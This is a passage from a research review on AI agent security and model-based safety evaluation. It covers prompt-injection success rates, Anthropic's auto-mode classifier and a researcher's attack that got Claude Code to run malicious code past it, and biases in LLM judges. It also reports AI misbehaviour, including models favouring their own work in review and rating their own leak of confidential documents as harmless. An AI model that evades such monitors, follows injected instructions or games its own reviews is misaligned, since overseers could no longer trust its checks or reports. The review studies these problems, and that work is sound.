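David C agrees about the cause but does not call for a general ban. He treats injection as a risk to manage, mainly by using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. On this view, the museum could use an agent with no access to anything valuable, while a power station might decide against one. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI likewise told ITPro that the finding shouldn't rule out AI for defensive work.

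Anthropic and OpenAI had not replied to ITPro by publication, but both have made relevant statements elsewhere. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic set out its position a month after the AI Now report, when it made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users, though it did not respond to the report directly.

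### Is a person a better check?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends a setting in which a classifier checks each action the agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. When the setting is off, the agent asks the user for permission instead. Anthropic compares auto mode with what users do when asked, which is to approve 97% of requests.

To measure the difference, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. The table below is based on Anthropic's published totals.

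| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These numbers strongly support AI Now's doubts about human approval, and they also support Anthropic's claim that auto mode is better than the approval it replaces. Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed.

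The study is a limited guide to security work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous. An attacker would try to make a harmful command look routine, which could lower the catch rate for both people and the classifier.

People may be more careful when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. So it hasn't claimed that the agents are safe without supervision in the settings that worry AI Now most.

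### How often injections succeed

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's cards give unusually detailed injection rates, so most of the available figures concern Claude. The figures below come from its 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the agency Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5, and The Decoder for Opus 5.

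| Model | Task | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | A single attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Any success within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | A single attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
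| Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

These rates can only be meaningfully compared within the same test. Opus 4.8's coding result is worse than the older Opus 4.6's, but its test may have been harder because the attacker adapted to its responses. Gray Swan's benchmark allows a fair comparison, and there the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 also resisted injection better across coding, computer use and browsing. In September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the tests in a newer card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including those for prompt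 injection. The table therefore describes models that Anthropic has since replaced.

The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured figure was 78.6%, so some situations must resist repeated attempts much better than others. But low rates still add up. If 0.41% is the chance per attempt, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Attackers of open-source software can make many attempts at once, because many people download the same library. If 10,000 agents reviewed a library that contained an attack with a 0.41% success rate, about 41 of them would fall for it.

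The table has no figures from security reviews of hostile code. The closest task is coding, but the coding agents in these tests mostly handle ordinary material.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test several models running in Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. It used 72 injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful injection would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

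| Agent and model | Automatic review on | No permission checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The results without permission checks show that two models missing the same boundary can fail at very different rates, and that most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the model rather than from auto mode. Training can evidently make attacks far less likely to succeed, even if AI Now is right that it can't remove the flaw. The Codex result could change, because OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published.

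Sonnet 5 was also among the models AI Now had successfully attacked in the same setting. The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks that it had optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and gave its agents a browser, while AI Now asked its agents to review code. Zero successes in a sample is also consistent with a small true success rate. If attacks could succeed in 4% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 72 would include none of those scenarios about 5% of the time.

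Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and evidence against relying on auto mode soon followed. In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run malicious code. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. These samples are too small to give a reliable success rate.

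As Willison later noted, this wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. A test that covers only prompt injections would therefore miss this kind of attack. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, the safeguard that had let the program start, blocked the attempt.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, looked for weaknesses in the auto mode classifier. The classifier initially missed 12% of Apollo's simulated attacks. After Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting, it missed 7%. Some of the attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from learning examples Anthropic had already seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be very different.

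Evidence from outside the AI companies is also encouraging. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that training against injection works, but he still wouldn't trust such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

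### What defenders gain

Security agents do find real flaws. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws a program's makers don't yet know about. According to an ITPro headline, OpenAI says a newer model specialised for security found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that models have helped cyber defenders in the company's Project Glasswing programme secure critically important software, but gives no count.

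These totals are impressive, but they come from companies that sell the models. They also don't give the agents' precision, which determines how much time maintainers would spend on false reports. A total can't show how many of the flaws were serious or how many would have been found by people anyway.

Auto mode also guards against an agent's own mistakes. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

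The balance between benefit and injection risk varies by task. A company that scans its own staff's code gets the benefit with relatively little risk, because the staff want the agent to find their mistakes. The museum's review of a stranger's library is much riskier. Large open-source projects fall between the two, since most contributors want the software to be secure but anyone can submit code.

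## How accurately do models judge other models' safety?

An evaluator can often confirm that a prompt injection worked by checking whether the agent ran the planted command. A harmful answer is harder to recognise because someone has to read it and decide whether it is harmful. Evaluators usually use a model as the judge, so the attack success rates they publish depend on its verdicts.

### From an answer to an attack success rate

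*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model paired with one prompt. The evaluator writes a template with the criteria, inserts the original request and the tested model's answer, and asks for a label, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", and an explanation. A program then extracts the label. Other judges give a score instead, and the evaluator counts any answer scoring above a threshold as harmful.

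Judge models sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to judge harmful material. This inherited weakness is unusual because the same reluctance makes a chatbot safer. Content filters on OpenAI's service blocked so many test items that the researchers had to drop three of its models. A few judges also made up a third label in a task that allowed only two. The evaluator has to decide how to count all these cases.

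Evaluators then combine the verdicts into a success rate, which can change greatly with the number of attempts allowed for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model and found a success rate of 83% when they counted a request as successful if the judge flagged at least one of 50 responses. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model, using one response per request. The judges and settings also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from allowing 50 attempts instead of one.

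False alarms also accumulate under this rule. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its refusals. With one response per request, the measured success rate is 5%. With 50 responses, and if the judge's mistakes are independent, it is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

In practice, a judge model's mistakes cluster on particular kinds of answer, so the true figure would be lower, but a perfectly safe chatbot could still appear very unsafe.

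Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce a misleading rate of unsafe answers if the requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one benchmark listed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found no single safety protocol that organisations apply consistently to leading models. Organisations use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts.

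### Position, length and style

A judge may respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, asking which answer was safer. They then made changes that did not affect the answers' safety: putting an apology at the start, citing a fake source, adding a closing offer of help, rewording an answer at greater length, or swapping the order of the pair.

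In one test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of it, and the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy that opened with an apology, though the rest of the text was identical, giving it a net preference (wins minus losses) of about 98%. Most of the other judges leaned the same way, but less strongly. Command R had a net preference of 49% against the apology, and the larger Command R Plus almost always correctly called a tie.

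Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, so apologies tend to appear in safe answers. A model can learn that association without learning what makes an answer safe. The researchers prompted all 11 general models to act as judges without fine-tuning them, so the fault was either already in the base model or came from the wording of the instructions.

The often-quoted 98% figure comes from comparing two nearly identical answers, which evaluators rarely do. A more realistic test altered all the answers from one of two models and measured how far that model's win rate moved. The apology moved it by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. Swapping the order of the answers moved it by up to 29 points. The longer wording made little difference, and the fake source lowered the win rate by up to eight points. A shift of 15 points could easily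 reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe.

The judges' agreement with people poorly predicted these faults. The judges matched the majority of three human annotators in 62% to 71% of comparisons. Larger models usually matched people more often, but they were not consistently harder to mislead.

Those judges came from 2024 or earlier. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including leading ones from early 2026, on the general quality of answers rather than safety. They showed each pair in both orders and measured:

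position bias = |share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5|

A position bias score of 0 means the judge had no overall preference for either position, and 0.5 means it always chose the same one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so an evaluator can't infer a judge's position bias from its model family. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias of the 21 judges, but its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next.

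Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict of any of the 21 models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added padding to answers and got more varied results. Some judges, including a Llama model, favoured the padded version, while a Claude model favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o showed almost no preference.

Position bias depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 in the test by Norman and colleagues. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four judges and 53% for the least consistent. A likely reason is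 that two competent summaries are often about equally good. Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Most attack success rates come from judges that read one answer at a time rather than comparing answers, so order doesn't distort these rates, but style still can. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for harmful content but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, the judge flagged responses that contained only a technical marker.

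### Near-chance accuracy on flagged answers

The most damaging evidence about safety judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). The study drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and sent them to four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. It tested the plain requests and four attack methods: GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

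A judge called StrongREJECT scored each response from 0 to 1. People then labelled responses that had scored above 0.5, which StrongREJECT therefore counted as harmful. They used a five-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Explicit refusal | Harmless |
| 2 | Indirect refusal | Harmless |
| 3 | Partial compliance | Harmful |
| 4 | Compliance with reservations | Harmful |
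| 5 | Full compliance | Harmful |

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired workers to label another 4,272. Each worker first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether a response was harmful.

People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%). The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but its counts are clear, and it also reports fewer responses at higher harm scores.

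The researchers then tested four other judges on these responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, which is built on Llama 2 13B. They selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and condition. Random guessing would score 50% on this set, and the judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

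The researchers attribute these failures to three distribution shifts:

- Attack shift: an attack can distort the tested model's writing, so a harmful response no longer looks like the ones the judge learned from.
- Model shift: each model has its own style, so a judge that reads one model well may misread another.
- Data shift: some kinds of harm are harder to recognise, as subtle propaganda is compared with explicit violence.

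The shifts also interact. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, but about 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy under one attack or on one model holds for others.

Choosing a better threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers tested this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the condition. At 0.48, its scores carried almost no information about harm, so no threshold could have separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

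### When all the judges agree

An evaluator without human labels might hope that agreement between judges is a sign of accuracy. The researchers tested this with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that label a response harmful, then:

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged this agreement score for each of the 100 requests, compared it with the judges' accuracy and found no reliable link. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

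The team released two datasets based on these results. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. To check that these items were hard for judges in general, the researchers repeatedly used three judges to choose difficult items and tested the fourth on them. Where the other three all failed, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the judges must have been reacting to the same misleading features.

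ReliableBench, by contrast, keeps the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Their average accuracy on these was 70%, which is still low for a benchmark designed to be easy to judge. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. The selected requests may also cover less of what evaluators care about, if the selection removed harms that are hard to recognise.

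### Correcting a success rate for false alarms

The researchers also estimated how far these mistakes inflate published results. They multiplied each reported success rate by the judge's precision:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

People found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so StrongREJECT's pooled precision was 21.6%. At that precision, a reported success rate of 80% would fall to about 17% (0.80 × 0.216) after correction.

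This pooled figure is only an illustration. It mixes four models and five conditions in proportions that partly reflect how many responses the team was able to label. A real correction needs the judge's precision for each combination of model and condition, and it can change the ranking of attacks. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N produces a very large number of responses to each request, so the judge has many chances to produce a false positive.

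The formula also leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. Including them gives:

true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of passed responses that are harmful

If 5% of the responses the judge passed were harmful, the 17% would rise to 18%. The actual share can't be calculated from the study, because people labelled only the responses the judge flagged. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both the harmful responses it misses and the harmless ones it flags.

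Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect. When a judge's precision is 21.6%, a single flagged response is weak evidence that an attack worked. But if the judge flags five responses to the same request, and each has an independent 21.6% chance of being harmful, there is a 70% chance that at least one is. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

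### How far the coin-flip result reaches

The filtering made this a much harder test than ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label, and at least one judge had mislabeled many of the remaining responses. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that a judge labels correctly, and it is right about only 55 of the other 100, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. A judge can therefore have an excellent validation score while its accuracy is close to chance on the responses that determine an attack success rate.

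Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, although no attack had distorted them. This also suggests that filtering explains more of the failure than the paper's emphasis on attacks implies.

The labels measured compliance rather than danger. Annotators counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to help with a harmful request, even if the instructions would never work. Precision would have been even lower under a stricter definition. But a judge that looks for usable instructions would be marked wrong for correctly applying its own standard. The refund request in Young's test of guard models raised the same problem.

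All four judges were open safety-specialised models from 2024 or earlier, so the study did not test a leading general model as a judge. The researchers did not attack proprietary models, partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests.

Small open judges are still in use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026) used three of them, Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, to score a method for repairing fine-tuned models. All three agreed on about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. Where the judges had only two labels to choose from, coin flips would have made all three agree 25% of the time.

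### Better results from general models

Biskupski and Kleber reached a much more favourable conclusion, also in March 2026. They tested 37 general models with five kinds of prompt on 534 items, covering tasks such as spotting illegal activity, personal information and factual mistakes. The best judge, GPT-4o with a prompt that asked it to reason before giving its verdict, had an F1 score of 0.96. Over five runs, the 12 models that reached the final stage gave the same verdicts at least 95% of the time.

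Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their test items. Biskupski and Kleber didn't select answers that had already misled a judge, and only 34 of their 534 items involved attacks. The rest were mainly answers to ordinary or openly harmful questions. Biskupski and Kleber also balanced the labels, used only short English exchanges, and had one person set the ground truth. They chose the finalists partly on a subset of the final test items, which probably raised the scores a little.

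The studies also used different judges. Biskupski and Kleber tested five specialised models, including Llama Guard 3, and all did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model given a simple prompt. These guards had not been trained for some of the tasks, such as spotting damage to a company's brand. Granite Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was designed for. The coin-flip study used only specialised judges, so its results may be weak evidence about GPT-4o. Running the general models on the 6,642 labelled responses would show how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from the items.

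When Biskupski and Kleber asked six judge models to review their own verdicts, scores fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

Several other studies checked their judges against human judgments before using them. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) studied how the form of a request affects safety, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looked for undesirable patterns in chatbot behaviour, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) scored both the reasoning and the final replies of reasoning models. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small, compressed judge on requests whose meaning depends heavily on context.

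Some of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Study | Items | Judge and people | People with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 | κ = 0.86 | One annotator |
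| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning only | 80 in the whole check | 84.7% | 80.9% |
| *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* | 54 | For most labels, about the same as always giving the commonest answer | One annotator |

The samples are small, but the better results came from capable general models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge also checked each response against a specific rule, which is easier than deciding whether it is "safe" in general. None of the four results shows how well a judge would do on responses that another judge had already flagged.

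### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues studied this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026). GPT-4o mini answered 300 English queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

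The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Question about the response | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
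| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed about the safety of advice 74% of the time, which was no better than chance. This can happen when one label is much more common than the other. If two judges independently label a random 90% of responses safe, they will agree 82% of the time.

Much of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it in regulated fields, while the other judges were more permissive. Neither position is obviously a mistake. The judges agreed more on violence and crime, but those responses were easier to label because GPT-4o mini had refused most of the requests or given standard warnings.

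Agreement about safety also varied by language, falling from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu on violence and crime. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi response unsafe because it had no warnings, but labelled the English original safe although it had no warnings either.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study measures consistency and can't show which judge was right. Its results are therefore compatible with the high scores that Biskupski and Kleber found. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, the judges and the person who set the ground truth used the same written criteria for each task. A judge may match one person's reading of a clear rule and still differ from other judges on an open question about safety.

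Human labels don't always settle such questions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined models that judge software-writing tasks, such as summarising code. Where human raters disagreed, combining their labels into one often made the models look as good as people or better. A high agreement score on contested material may therefore reflect how the researchers combined the labels more than how well the model judges.

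*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, would follow a changed safety policy in their prompt, as an organisation with its own policy would need them to. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even in a neutral question. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the normal policy changed their accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

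The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. Most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and two of the specialised judges did worse when the prompts were harmful in the usual sense. The difficulty came mainly from conflict between the policy and the idea of safety that the models had already learned. A judge made by prompting inherits that idea from its base model. A pharmacy chain that lets its chatbot discuss overdoses could say so in the judge's instructions and still get verdicts that reflect the model developer's policy.

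Alloula and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they kept the definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to a new policy. The judges still changed fewer verdicts than they should have, and the researchers warn that a more adaptable judge is also more easily misled by incorrect information in its prompt.

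## Do model judges favour related models?

A model judge is most likely to miss faults that it has itself, so it matters whether it is related to the model it grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI tests in which OpenAI's models were the most commonly used judges and some models graded their own answers.

Three effects could make a judge score a related model too highly. In self-preference, the judge favours its own text. It may also favour text from models that resemble it, whoever developed them. In preference leakage, it favours a model that was trained on text from the judge or one of the judge's relatives.

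### Preferring its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. All three tended to favour their own. Quality alone couldn't explain this, because the choices conflicted. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time, at least one of them is overrating its own work.

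GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. The researchers suspected that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it.

The effect also appears in current models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, again without names. The researchers measured:

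rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2 places. All the judges rank the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the judges didn't need to be told which answers were theirs to favour them. The measure compares judges with each other rather than with doctors, so it can't show whose ranking was right.

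### Rating its own actions

Coding agents often review changes that they have just made. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rate actions in this situation. Each model saw the same action presented either as material from the user in a new conversation or as something the model had done earlier in the conversation.

In one test, models wrote repairs for real software, and the software's own tests showed which repairs worked. When a model rated a repair in a new conversation, the AUROC (the probability of rating a working repair above a faulty one) was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the repair in a single response, mainly because ratings for faulty repairs rose. In another setting, a model reviewing its own work was five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated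 the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. In the coding tests, the effect also mostly disappeared when another model's code was put in the same place in the conversation. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on a stored set of examples would therefore see an AUROC of 0.99 and probably miss the problem. Moving the review to a new conversation largely avoids it. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they may not predict the size of the effect in a long working session.

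### Are its own answers simply better?

A strong model usually writes better answers than its rivals, so if it judges accurately, it should often prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. They looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, they were right 95 to 97% of the time on maths problems and 81 to 89% of the time on factual and coding questions.

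The objection is therefore largely correct, but it leaves out the cases that matter most in a test. When Qwen2.5 72B had the wrong answer to a maths problem and the other model had the right one, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The two results are compatible because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 950 and in 43 of the other 50. Then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has missed 86% of its own mistakes.

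Even those 43 votes may not be due to favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's worse answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and ran the comparison again. A judge that favours itself should support its own answer more than the substitute. They repeated four earlier studies with this method, including those by Panickssery and Chen. The table shows the average probability that the judge assigned to the worse answer in some of these tests.

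| Judge | Test | Support for its own worse answer | Extra support compared with another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 gave other models' worse summaries more support than its own, which seriously weakens the 2024 result, although this reversal depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse. The self-preference that exceeded the control was often large in the bigger models, though the maths figure for Qwen comes from only 20 problems.

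*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that quality explained an apparent bias. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own work and for others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work highly.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) give stronger evidence of a real effect in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked judges yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether it would pass a particular test, and then ran the tests. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so its high ratio comes from a small number of mistakes.

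Those mistakes might be harder to spot. The researchers checked this by comparing code of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 judges. GPT-5's failures come from problems it couldn't solve, while many of the weaker models' failures probably come from problems GPT-5 could solve, so Roytburg's explanation may still account for part of the gap.

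The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own style, an equally capable judge from another family should do better. If the judge errs because it can't solve the problem itself, the evaluator needs a judge that can, or an answer key. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduced the bias in Chen's tests, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results once they applied their control.

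### Preferring similar models

Answer quality can also distort measurements of favouritism within a model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families, though no judge saw its own text. The obvious measure of bias is how much more a judge favours its own family's answers than those of other families. On this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had almost none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

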